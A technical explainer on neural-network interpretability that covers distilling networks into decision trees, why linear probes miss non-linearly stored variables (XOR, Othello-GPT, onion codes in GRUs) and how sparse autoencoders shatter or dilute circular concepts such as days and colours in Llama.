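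Even the widest search at depth five tried only about 0.02% of the possible conditions, which suggests that these networks represented the steps of their trees linearly. Someone who saw only the 75% fidelity in the rows with 10 candidates might decide that the network was not a tree, when an exact tree existed and the search had discarded some of its parts. The same would happen if the network computed a tree but stored its steps in a non-linear code, because the first phase would drop conditions that the tree needs and the second would return the best tree it could build from the rest.

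Boix-Adserà acknowledges that many networks compute functions that no small tree matches. Distillation as defined above can then be impossible even with unlimited data. In the paper's deliberately trivial example, there is only one input, the target outputs 0, and the simpler class contains only the function that outputs 1, so the error is 100% whatever algorithm is used.

For such cases there is a weaker goal, agnostic distillation. The algorithm only has to come close to the best member of the class $\mathcal{G}$:

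$$\mathrm{error}(\hat g) - \min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \mathrm{error}(g) \le \varepsilon$$

The minimum error is the residual risk, and the definition does not limit how large it can be. Every tree with 8 leaves has an error of 50% on the 40-bit parity, so an algorithm that returned any of them would solve the agnostic problem perfectly. A proof that a distillation method works in this sense therefore does not guarantee that its output resembles the network.

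Misfit can also increase the number of inputs needed to find the best explanation. When the class can match every possible target to any accuracy, about $\ln(1/\delta)/\varepsilon$ random inputs are enough if computing time is unlimited. For $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.01$ that is 461, however large the class is. For agnostic distillation, Boix-Adserà constructs a class for which the number needed grows in proportion to the number of possible inputs, and at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ it is at least a quarter of them. In this construction, the target always outputs 0, and every candidate outputs 1 on one input from each of many pairs. The best candidate outputs 1 on the rarer input in every pair, so the algorithm has to estimate how common each input is.

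Small trees avoid this extreme because there are relatively few of them. By a standard counting argument, fewer than a million random inputs are enough to identify a nearly optimal 8-leaf tree on 40 bits at the same $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. But if the network computes parity, that tree will be wrong on half of all inputs.

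## Linear probes for information that is stored non-linearly

Boix-Adserà's distillation method can miss steps of a tree if the network stores those steps non-linearly. A linear probe can miss a variable in the same way, so a low score does not show that the network lacks the variable. Even when two activations determine a variable exactly, the best-fitting linear probe may predict one half on every input.

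### What a linear probe assumes

According to the linear representation hypothesis, a network represents features of its input as directions in activation space. In the simplest version, the activation vector is a sum

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i(x)\, a_i$$

where $z_i(x)$ is the strength of feature $i$ on input $x$ and $a_i$ is its direction. A linear probe for feature $i$ uses a vector $b_i$ of its own and computes $b_i \cdot f(x)$, usually plus a constant. It therefore assumes that one direction gives the right reading whatever else the activations contain.

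Linear probes assume that features can be read out linearly. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, prove that this is a stronger assumption than the linear representation hypothesis, which says only that features are stored as directions. When a probe with direction $b_i$ reads feature $i$, its output includes a term $z_j\,(b_i \cdot a_j)$ for every other active feature $j$, where $z_j$ is that feature's value and $a_j$ is its direction. These terms add up to interference. Suppose at most $k$ of the $m$ features are active on any input. If the decoder can be any algorithm, a number of neurons proportional to $k \log(m/k)$ is enough to recover them all. If the decoder has to be linear, the number must grow at least in proportion to $(k^2/\log k)\log(m/k)$. A layer between these two sizes could store every feature as a direction, and linear probes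 would still misread some of them because of interference.

Lee and colleagues argue that the hypothesis is testable only for a stated model, layer, variable and set of inputs. They propose that a layer linearly represents a variable $y$ if some $W$ and $b$ satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(W f(x) + b,\; y(x)\big)\big] \le \varepsilon$$

where $\ell$ measures the error. The smallest value of the left side is the residual risk for the class of linear probes, and $\varepsilon$ supplies the cut-off that the residual risk lacks. Whether the network uses the variable is a separate claim, and testing it requires changing the activations and observing the outputs.

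### Four points that no line separates

Suppose a layer has two neurons, $a$ and $b$, which each take the value −1 or 1, with all four combinations equally likely. The variable $y$ is 1 if the neurons differ and 0 if they agree. This function is exclusive or (XOR), the two-bit parity from the previous section applied to activations.

A least-squares probe gives both neurons a weight of zero. Whether $a$ is −1 or 1, $y$ is 1 in half the cases, so $a$ and $y$ have zero covariance, and the same is true of $b$ and $y$. The probe therefore always predicts its intercept, which is the mean of $y$, 1/2. Logistic regression gives the same answer. With all weights at zero, it predicts a probability of 1/2 everywhere, and the errors on the four points cancel in every component of the gradient. Because the loss is convex, this is the minimum.

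| a | b | y | Fitted linear probe | Best threshold | Two ReLU units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The fifth column shows a line placed by hand, which predicts 1 unless both neurons are 1. It classifies three of the four points correctly, and no line does better. The origin is halfway between the two points with $y = 1$ and also halfway between the two points with $y = 0$, so a line that separated the pairs would need to have the origin on both of its sides. The residual risk is therefore 25% when counting errors. Under squared error it is 1/4, the entire variance of $y$.

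The last column is $\tfrac12\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b) + \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a)\big]$, where ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A probe with two hidden units can compute this and predict $y$ correctly every time. Someone who fitted only the linear probe would conclude that the layer contains no information about $y$.

The score is such a clear warning only because the four points are equally common. If the combination (−1, −1) makes up 10% of inputs and the others 30% each, logistic regression classifies 90% of inputs correctly, compared with 60% for always predicting 1. The information is stored in exactly the same way, but the probe's accuracy now looks like decent evidence that it is stored linearly.

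### Othello-GPT

The best-known case involves Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board, and each move flips the opposing discs that it traps between two of the mover's own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random games to predict a legal next move from only the list of squares played. The trained model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, although it was given neither the rules nor the board.

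Li and colleagues then probed the activations for the state of each square: black, white or empty. Linear probes had an error of at least 20.4% at every layer, not much below their 26.7% error on a network with random weights. Probes with one hidden layer had an error as low as 1.7%. The researchers concluded that if the network represented the board, the representation had no simple linear form.

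The linear probe's error rate is close to what it would be without any information about colour. About 47% of squares are occupied, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest would be wrong on about 23.5% of all squares.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network but labelled each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it was or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. Linear probes for colour reached 75% accuracy in their experiments, and linear probes for "mine, yours or empty" reached 99.6%, higher than the 98.7% of a non-linear colour probe.

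The two sets of labels differ by an XOR with the turn: a disc is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "yours" on white's turn. If a network stores ownership and turn as two directions, colour has the four-point pattern in the table above. Separate linear colour probes for each player's turns would also have worked, because "black" always means "mine" on black's turns and "yours" on white's.

Both studies used linear probes, but Nanda and colleagues probed for a different variable, and the error fell from 25% to 0.4%. A poor fit can therefore come from the researcher's choice of variable as well as from the choice of probe. They warn of "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model, and give the example of a neuron whose activation is the squared distance between two objects. The neuron encodes distance non-linearly but squared distance linearly, and neither description is obviously right.

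The linear hypothesis is also hard to refute if researchers are free to relabel, since for almost any code they can find a variable that it stores linearly. In this case, Nanda and colleagues had separate evidence for the new labels. They added the probes' directions to the activations to change the owner of one disc, then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions had an average of 0.10 errors per position, against 2.72 without the edit. Li and colleagues' more elaborate edits, which used gradients from the non-linear probe, left 0.12.

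Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, revisits these scores with better reference points. The floor is the accuracy one can get from simple facts about the input, and the ceiling is the accuracy possible from the full input. The share of the gap that a probe recovers is

$$U = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

For Othello, the floor came from classifiers that received summaries of the moves, such as which player placed each disc, but did not compute the flips. They reached 80% on colour, while the linear colour probe reached only 74% in this data. The linear ownership probe recovered 92% of the gap above its own floor. A non-linear colour probe recovered only 45% with Garg's choice of decoders, so changing the label from colour to ownership helped more than using a stronger probe.

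### Onion representations

Relabelling worked for Othello because a single extra bit, whose turn it is, connects the two descriptions. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found a code with no similarly simple relabelling. They trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), which read a sequence one step at a time and keep a single state vector, to repeat up to nine random tokens from a set of 30. The state after the last input token has to hold the whole sequence.

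The smallest networks store every token along the same direction whatever its position, and mark the position by magnitude. In an idealised version, where each position has 0.4 times the scale of the one before, the sequence A, B, C becomes

$$h = e_A + 0.4\,e_B + 0.16\,e_C$$

where $e_A$ is the direction for token A. All the later terms together have a total scale below 1, so A dominates and the output layer can identify it. The network then receives A back as its next input and subtracts $e_A$, which leaves B as the largest term. Csordás and colleagues call these onion representations because the network has to peel off each layer before it can read the next.

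The second token has no direction of its own, because $e_B$ also appears in the state when B comes first or third. One could train a separate linear probe for each possible sequence of earlier tokens, much as one could train a separate colour probe for each player's turns, but this would take 30 probes for the second position, 900 for the third, and more than 600 billion for the ninth.

To test which code the networks use, the researchers edited the state to change one or more tokens and counted how often the network produced the intended sequence. One method looked for a separate linear subspace for each position, and another looked for one for each pair of neighbouring tokens. The onion method added the difference between two learned token vectors, scaled for the position. The researchers also trained probes to read the sequence from the state.

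| Size of the state | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit: subspace per token | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Edit: subspace per pair | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Edit: onion | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |
| Probe: linear | 1% | 1% | 31% | 89% | 97% | 99% |
| Probe: non-linear | 2% | 4% | 55% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Probe: onion | 92% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

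At size 64, the network repeats 97% of sequences correctly, but both standard probes fail almost completely. A researcher who compared only these two probes would see a three-point gap between them and might conclude that the state did not contain the sequence. The onion probe succeeds because it subtracts one token at a time, as the network does.

A weak search for subspaces could also have caused the zeros in the first two rows. Csordás and colleagues checked this with GRUs of the same size that did not receive their own outputs as inputs, and so could not peel. The edits to token pairs worked 95% of the time in those GRUs at size 64, so the search can find subspaces in a state that small.

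The onion edits also work 94% of the time on the largest networks, where edits that use a separate subspace for each token work every time. Success with the onion method therefore doesn't by itself show that a network uses an onion code. The researchers suggest that the method's learned scales are flexible enough to imitate the way the larger networks store positions. The evidence for an onion code in the small networks is that the onion method works there and the linear ones do not.

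Csordás and colleagues thought of this code after plotting the GRUs' update gates, which control how much of each new token enters the state. In the small networks, all the gates closed gradually and together. Adding capacity to a probe would not have revealed the code. It suits a task in which the network reads a list in order, and the researchers did not test whether it occurs in transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

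### Evidence from language models

Few researchers still defend the strong form of the hypothesis for language models. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls it "almost certainly false" for transformers, but finds abundant evidence that directions approximate some features well over a useful range. The circular representation of the days of the week is one counterexample to the strong form.

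Other evidence is harder to interpret, because a failed linear fit can mean that the information is stored non-linearly, stored elsewhere, or poorly learned. Lee and colleagues describe 2025 work in which researchers looked for a linear map from the representation of a subject to that of a related object in GPT-J and OLMo, two open language models. The researchers found a map for relations whose pairs often occur together in the training data, such as country and capital, but not for rarer ones, such as company and chief executive. No one has identified how the models encode the rarer relations.

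*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tried to read the answer from intermediate layers with increasingly flexible decoders, across 72 combinations of 12 tasks and six models. The simplest decoder, which applies the model's own output layer to the activations, worked in 61 cases. Adjusting the scale and offset of each coordinate added one more, and a small non-linear probe added five. No decoder worked in the remaining five. The five cases that needed the non-linear probe look like non-linear codes, but a trained linear probe might have worked on some of them too, since neither of the simpler decoders could learn its own directions.

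*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) compares linear probes with probes that can also multiply two linear readings. On a task about agreement between tokens in the Pythia language models, the probes that could multiply scored 16.8 to 20.0 points higher on AUROC, a measure of how well a probe ranks positive cases above negative ones. But whether two tokens agree is an XOR-like question, so a probe would have to multiply two readings to answer it even if the model stored the relevant property of each token along a direction.

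Some codes have been proven non-linear, and many features are close to linear, but there is little basis for estimating how common each kind is. Lee and colleagues point out that researchers who never try non-linear methods cannot rule out that such methods would give stronger results.

### When the probe computes the variable itself

Comparing the accuracy of a linear and a non-linear probe does not reliably show whether a variable is stored non-linearly. In the onion networks, both probes can fail on information that is fully present. A large gap in accuracy is also ambiguous, because the non-linear probe may compute the variable from other information in the activations.

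In the XOR example, suppose neuron $a$ marks whether a sentence is a question and neuron $b$ marks whether it mentions a city. The probe with two hidden units can then predict perfectly whether exactly one of these is true, even if the network never combines them. In the extreme case, if the activations preserve the whole input, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task on top of them, as *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) observes.

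Linear probes have a milder version of the same problem, since they can score well on activations from random networks. In the Othello study, Li and colleagues' non-linear probes had an error of 25% or more on a random network, so they could not compute the board state from whatever record of the moves such a network retains. The drop to 1.7% on the trained network therefore reflects something that training added.

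**Control tasks.** Hewitt and Liang propose a more direct test of what a probe can learn by itself. They give each word in the vocabulary a random label and train the same kind of probe to predict it. Nothing about language would help with this task, so the probe has to memorise which label goes with which word. They define

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

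They tested this on parts of speech, using activations from ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one large hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The second probe's extra 0.1 points on the real task are poor evidence that the information is stored non-linearly. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points, while dropout, the usual way to constrain such probes, did not reliably help.

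Barez and colleagues' 2026 survey still presents control tasks as a way to check a probe, and these tasks can overturn a finding. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, the non-linear probe seemed to find the colour of objects in all six models, with the right answer among its top ten guesses 82% to 88% of the time. It scored 88% to 99% on the control task, so the researchers did not count the colour as decodable.

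Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that control tasks give each word the same label in every context, whereas "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. The ideal control probe is therefore a pure memoriser, which makes the task unlike real language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when the activations came from a random model. Control accuracy therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe, which makes it a poor measure of the probe alone.

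Control tasks detect memorisation, but they can miss a probe that computes XOR itself, which takes very few parameters. A probe with two hidden units can memorise very little, so it would do badly on a control task with a large vocabulary and look highly selective. It would still compute the XOR of any two bits it could read.

**Description length.** Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort a probe needs as well as how accurate it becomes. Imagine sending the labels $y_1, \dots, y_n$ to someone who already has the activations. The sender transmits a first block of $n_1$ labels without any model. Both sides then train the same probe on that block, use its predictions to compress the next one, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. With $K$ possible labels and blocks $B_1, \dots, B_S$, the total length in bits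 is

$$L = n_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{s=2}^{S} \; \sum_{j \in B_s} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_s(y_j)}$$

where $q_s(y_j)$ is the probability that a probe trained on all the blocks before $B_s$ gives to the correct label $y_j$. A probe that learns the rule from few examples gives a short code. On parts of speech, a flexible probe reached 97.5% on the real task and 91.9% on the control, but the code lengths were 96 and 515 kilobits. The difference is much clearer than in the accuracies, and Voita and Titov found it stable across ten probe sizes, so nobody has to tune the probe to see it. The measure does not show who computed the variable, though. A small network can learn XOR from a few examples, so its code would be short whether or not the target model ever combined the two bits.

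**Limits on the form of the probe.** Lee and Kondor look for a principled way to allow some non-linearity in probes. They prove that, under mild conditions, two models with the same final output scores have final-layer activations that differ only by an invertible linear map, plus a shift if the output layer has a bias. They therefore require that any such change of coordinates turn each probe in the class of allowed probes into another probe in that class. If the class must also have a finite number of free coefficients and be closed under addition and scaling, it must consist of all polynomials up to some degree, with degree 1 giving linear probes.

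A polynomial probe of degree 2 can read XOR, since $y = (1 - ab)/2$ when $a$ and $b$ are ±1, and it can also read variables that depend on the length of the activation vector. A full quadratic probe on 512 activations has 131,841 coefficients per output, compared with 513 for a linear probe, so Lee and Kondor use products of a few linear readings. The degree limits how much a probe can compute, but any probe that can recognise a stored XOR can also compute one from two separate bits.

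To find out whether the network uses the variable, a researcher has to intervene, as in the Othello and GRU experiments. If the network ignored the XOR of two neurons, changing the XOR while holding fixed everything the network does use would not change the outputs. But an edit also requires assuming where and how the network stores the variable, and a flexible enough assumption raises the same problem as a flexible probe.

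## Sparse autoencoders trained on features that lie on curves

A researcher has to choose a variable before training a probe, and the Othello experiments showed how much the results depend on that choice. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't require this choice, because it learns a dictionary of directions without labels. But each dictionary entry is still a single direction. When the values of a concept lie on a circle, an SAE can reproduce 99% of the variance and still split the circle into two dozen features that seem unrelated.

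### What the equations assume

Apart from a constant, an SAE's reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is a sum of fixed directions $d_i$ of length 1, with the non-negative activations $z_i$ as weights. In the original design, training minimises the average of

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The second term, the L1 penalty, raises the loss in proportion to $\lambda$ when latents activate, so most latents stay at zero. TopK SAEs don't need this penalty because $k$ already limits how many latents are active.

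These equations suit a network that adds up a few concepts at a time, each with its own direction and a strength. Formality might work this way, since a text can be more or less formal. Days of the week fit less well, because Tuesday is not a stronger version of Monday and the week starts again after Sunday.

### Days, years and colours in Llama

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, an April 2026 paper by Bhalla, Fel and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire, maps several such concepts in Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model. The researchers wrote prompts that differ mainly in one concept, such as 420 sentences that give a time and a day, and plotted the activations at layer 19. Days of the week lay on a circle, years on a helix, and colours on a bowl-shaped surface with hue varying around the bowl. These smooth curves and surfaces are examples of manifolds.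 When Bhalla and colleagues moved an activation in small steps from one colour or temperature to the next, the probabilities of the matching words changed smoothly.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared steering along a curve with steering in a straight line. They asked the same model questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", averaged the activations for each answer, and drew a smooth curve through the averages. When they replaced the model's activation with points along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the probability moved to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. When they used points on the straight line between the same endpoints, the probability jumped between days that are not neighbours, and unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any single day.

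Distance along the curve also correlated better than straight-line distance with how far apart the model's answers were. The correlations were 0.89 against 0.53 for months, and 0.999 against 0.36 for people's ages. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes a similar effect when a language model predicts numbers from a normal distribution. Steering in a straight line from a mean of 300 towards 700 made the predictions far too spread out when the mean reached 500, while steering along the curve preserved the shape of the distribution.

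### A circle made of straight lines

Suppose the activations lie on a unit circle, $x = (\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, with every angle equally likely. Their mean is zero and their total variance is 1. Let an SAE have $n$ evenly spaced directions, with only the nearest one active on each input. If $x$ is at an angle $\varphi$ from that direction, the best activation is $\cos\varphi$, and the squared error is $\sin^2\varphi$. Since $\varphi$ is spread evenly between $-\pi/n$ and $\pi/n$, the explained variance is

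$$1 - \mathbb{E}[\sin^2\varphi] = \frac12 + \frac{n}{4\pi}\sin\frac{2\pi}{n}$$

A TopK SAE with $k = 1$ reaches exactly this value if its encoder and decoder use the same directions.

Four latents that point east, north, west and south also give an exact solution. At 30 degrees, the east latent has an activation of 0.87 and the north latent 0.5, and together they reconstruct $x$ without error. West and south need latents of their own because activations cannot be negative.

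| Latents | Active at once | Explained variance | Average sum of activations | Training loss at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 81.8% | 0.90 | 0.272 |
| 8 | 1 | 95.0% | 0.97 | 0.147 |
| 24 | 1 | 99.4% | 1.00 | 0.105 |
| 4 | up to 2 | 100% | 1.27 | 0.127 |

The 24 latents have a lower training loss than the exact solution. The L1 penalty grows with the sum of the activations, which is smallest when some latent points in almost the same direction as $x$. An SAE can therefore keep lowering its loss by adding directions, even when a few already reconstruct the circle perfectly.

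Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove this for features that fill a sphere in any number of dimensions. The proof applies to the L1 penalty but not to TopK. They also prove a bound for any SAE that can activate only $k$ latents for a $d$-dimensional feature. If $k$ is smaller than $d$, the number of latents needed for a worst-case error of $\varepsilon$ grows at least in proportion to $(1/\varepsilon)^{(d-k)/k}$. With one active latent, the exponent is 1 for a circle, so halving the error takes about twice as many latents. For a six-dimensional feature, the exponent is 5, so halving the error multiplies the bound by 32.

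If the circle represents the time of day, each of the 24 latents is active for one hour, or 15 degrees, and inactive otherwise. A researcher would find one latent for noon, another for one o'clock, and so on, all with accurate labels. Neither the list of latents nor the explained variance of 99.4% shows that one o'clock lies between noon and two o'clock. The explained variance could be just as high if the hours were 24 unrelated directions. The decoder retains the circle, since all 24 directions lie in one plane, but a researcher would have to know which 24 latents to compare, out of tens of thousands, to see this.

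Real dictionaries contain similar lists. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* describes a latent labelled "Cold weather and its effects" that is active at one end of Llama's temperature curve, and another about extreme heat at the opposite end. In Mistral-7B, another open language model, Dalili and Mahdavi found 77 latents that respond to the names of months. The 12 that contribute most to the representation of months account for only 28% of the group's activation on those names.

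### When tiling leaves fewer latents for rare features

Covering a curve with many narrow latents is called tiling. Because a dictionary has a limited size, latents that tile one curve are unavailable for other concepts. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat this as a budgeting problem. Feature $i$ is present on a share $p_i$ of inputs, and with $n_i$ latents the average loss on it is $L_i(n_i)$. If each latent serves only one feature, and different features lie in orthogonal subspaces, the losses add up. The best dictionary of $N$ latents then minimises

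$$\sum_i p_i L_i(n_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i n_i = N$$

If every feature is a direction that is either on or off, one latent is enough for each. The best dictionary with $N$ latents then covers the $N$ most common features, and a larger one adds rarer features. But if a feature lies on a curve, every extra latent for it can lower the loss a little further. The hundredth latent for a very common curve may therefore reduce the total loss more than the first latent for a rare feature.

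Which effect dominates depends on two exponents. Suppose that the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature is proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and that the loss on each feature falls as $n^{-\beta}$, where $n$ is the number of latents assigned to it. If $\alpha < \beta$, the number of features with at least one latent grows in proportion to the dictionary size $N$. If $\beta < \alpha$, it grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. For example, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, a dictionary 1,000 times larger has latents for only about 126 times as many features.

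A single curve can cause the problem. In one simulation, Michaud and colleagues made the most common feature a manifold with a small $\beta$ and every other feature an on-off direction, with $\alpha = 0.5$. An SAE with 100 million latents covered only 3 million features, because it used the other 97 million latents on the manifold.

Michaud and colleagues do not know whether this happens in practice. When they trained SAEs on synthetic hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, $\beta$ was about 0.05, and the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents. But when the vectors varied in length, between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension, as in the exact solution for the circle. They consider varying lengths more realistic. They also checked Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma models, and found few latents with nearly identical directions,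 which is some evidence against very fine tiling there.

The result for varying lengths may not carry over to TopK, because the SAEs in those experiments used ReLU and JumpReLU, whose latents are active on one side of a plane. On a circle of fixed radius, a straight cut can isolate a short arc. When lengths vary, the same cut also includes long vectors in neighbouring directions and misses short vectors in the right direction. Hindupur and colleagues point out that TopK latents can separate inputs by angle. With one active latent, the explained variances in the table would be the same for any mix of lengths, because the error and the variance grow by the same factor.

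Dalili and Mahdavi counted how many TopK SAE latents it takes to account for 90% of a synthetic feature. With 64 active latents per input, it took about 32 for 16-dimensional features and about 8 for 4-dimensional features, or about two per dimension. With only 32 active latents, the count rose to 647 for the 16-dimensional features but stayed near 8 for the 4-dimensional ones.

### Capture, shattering and dilution

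Ideally, an SAE would represent a curve with a small fixed group of latents that work like coordinates. Bhalla and colleagues call this subspace capture. Leaving aside constant offsets, an SAE captures a manifold $\mathcal{M}$ at precision $\varepsilon$ if there is a group $S$ of at most $k_{\mathcal{M}}$ latents such that

$$\Big\lVert x - \sum_{i \in S} z_i(x)\, d_i \Big\rVert \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } x \in \mathcal{M}$$

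Here $k_{\mathcal{M}}$ is the dimension of the flat space that contains the manifold. It is 2 for a circle and 3 for a helix, although one number specifies the position along either.

They prove that low reconstruction error leads to capture if the dictionary contains $k_{\mathcal{M}}$ directions that span this space and no two of its directions are too similar. For a circle, the cosine between any two directions must be below 1/3 in absolute value. This rules out opposite pairs such as east and west, so the exact four-latent solution doesn't meet the condition. The proof doesn't need such pairs because it replaces the SAE's encoder with an idealised one that can use negative activations.

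Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two ways a sparse autoencoder can fail to capture a curve even when its reconstruction error is low. In shattering, different parts of the curve activate almost entirely different latents, as in the example of the 24 hours. In dilution, several latents are active at each point and neighbouring points share many of them, but no group of $k_{\mathcal{M}}$ latents covers the whole curve.

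To observe all three regimes, the researchers built a synthetic benchmark from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres, tori, helices and Möbius strips. They placed each shape in a random subspace of a 128-dimensional space. Each of the two million training vectors was the sum of four points, each from a different shape. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents and values of $k$ from 3 to 25. For each shape, they then picked the $k_{\mathcal{M}}$ latents whose directions fitted it best and measured how much of its variance those latents reproduced.

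Capture was best near $k = 4$ active latents. With fewer, the shapes shattered, and with more, they became diluted. This is a little surprising, because specifying points on four of these shapes takes about ten coordinates on average, so the setting with the most compact groups has too few active latents for perfect reconstruction.

*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) shows that block-sparse featurizers can recover such shapes. These models switch whole groups of directions on or off together and allow negative activations within a group. On a similar mixture of synthetic shapes, they reproduced 93% to 97% of each shape's variance, against about 53% for a TopK SAE. The SAE therefore fell short because of its form, since the shapes were recoverable from the data.

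**Llama 3.1 8B.** Bhalla and colleagues then trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama, using 500 million tokens of text and dictionaries of 32,768 or 65,536 latents. They analysed only the sixteen SAEs with an explained variance above 85%, which ranged from 85.1% to 96.1%. For each concept, they added latents to the group one at a time. On average, the variance the group reproduced kept rising well past $k_{\mathcal{M}}$ latents before it levelled off, so there was no compact capture.

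Individual latents covered parts of the curves. On the curve for years, some latents were active on every tenth year, following the last digit, while others carried information about the decade. On the curve for days of the week, latents favoured particular days. Because many of these ranges overlapped, Bhalla and colleagues classify the SAEs as diluted rather than shattered. Explained variance did not reveal this because it measures only the total reconstruction, not how many latents share a concept.

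### Finding groups from co-activation

To recover a curve from a finished SAE, a researcher has to find the latents that belong to it. A dictionary of 32,768 latents has about 537 million pairs, so inspecting them by hand is not an option. Bhalla and colleagues propose using the pattern of which latents are active together. They set $s_i$ to 1 if latent $i$ is active and to −1 if it is not, and fit

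$$\log p(s) = \text{constant} + \sum_i h_i s_i + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j$$

This is the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. The number $h_i$ accounts for how often latent $i$ is active. The coupling $J_{ij}$ measures the link between latents $i$ and $j$ after allowing for all the others. It is positive if the two tend to be active together and negative if each tends to be inactive when the other is active. An algorithm groups latents with strong couplings of either sign, and the researchers keep the groups whose activations vary mainly along a few dimensions.

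They compared five measures of similarity on nine Llama latents, three each for colours, days and temperature. They had chosen these latents using labelled data. The Ising couplings separated the three concepts clearly, while the cosine between decoder directions did not. A much simpler measure, the probability that one latent is active given that another is, worked about as well as the Ising couplings. Nine latents are too few to show that the Ising model is worth the extra computation.

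The method found groups for temperature, colours and political bias in an SAE with 32,768 latents, without using labels. It also found a group nobody had been looking for, which tracks how uncertain or imprecise a measurement is in scientific text.

The signs of the couplings do not always identify the regime. In theory, latents that capture a curve should have positive couplings, latents that shatter it should have negative ones, and dilution should produce a mixture. But the exact solution for the circle can look like dilution even though its reconstruction is perfect. East and west are never active together, and neither are north and south, so these two pairs have negative couplings. Each of the other four pairs is often active together. If the circle is absent from most inputs, these four pairs have positive couplings because their latents are also inactive together.

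The final check would reject the 24-hour group. Only one latent is active at a time, so the activations vary about equally along all their dimensions. Negative couplings alone are not enough to accept the group. Most files use only one programming language, so latents for 24 languages might also exclude each other without forming a curve. The decoder directions would help tell these cases apart, because the hours lie in one plane and unrelated languages would not. Bhalla and colleagues also got their clearest pictures of Llama's curves by projecting activations onto the space that a group's directions span.

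The method works worst under dilution, because dilution does not produce well-defined groups. This is also the most important case, since the researchers found dilution in Llama. They call the approach a workaround, and Goodfire does not consider it the most efficient way to find curves.

### Lost information or scattered information

Bhalla and colleagues believe that curved concepts explain several well-known problems with SAEs. Training again from a different random seed yields different latents, steering with a single latent often works poorly, and automatic descriptions of latents can be misleading. They attribute these problems largely to interpreting single directions, because they argue that an SAE that reconstructs activations well must preserve the activations' geometry somewhere. They did not repeat the failed tests with groups of latents, so their evidence is indirect.

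The argument also depends on how good the reconstruction is. In the four-latent circle with one active latent, the points at 30 and −30 degrees both activate the east latent at 0.87, so no method can tell them apart from the latents, even by reading them together. A reconstruction that explains 85% of the variance over all activations can still lose this kind of information about a particular concept, because the reconstruction error may contain the part that distinguishes the concept's values.

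In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) provide partial support on differences between seeds. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same activations from GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and checked how often each latent had a close match in the other runs. About 52% of latents had a match in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% had one in at most 5%. The unstable latents differed from run to run, but they spanned similar subspaces. In synthetic data, latents for features in a shared plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, while latents for other features nearly always did. We would expect this if training picks different directions within the same subspace each time.

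The evidence that these regions contain curved concepts is weaker. The subspace of the unstable latents had an effective dimension of about 60% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, far more than a circle or a helix needs. Many of these latents responded to word fragments or punctuation, and removing them had little effect on the model's predictions. SAEs with an L1 penalty, trained on the same activations, had fewer than 1% unstable latents, though they reconstructed less of the variance. The instability therefore depends on the choice of SAE and can't be explained by the geometry of the activations alone. Gerasimov and colleagues note that their results do not account for every unstable latent.

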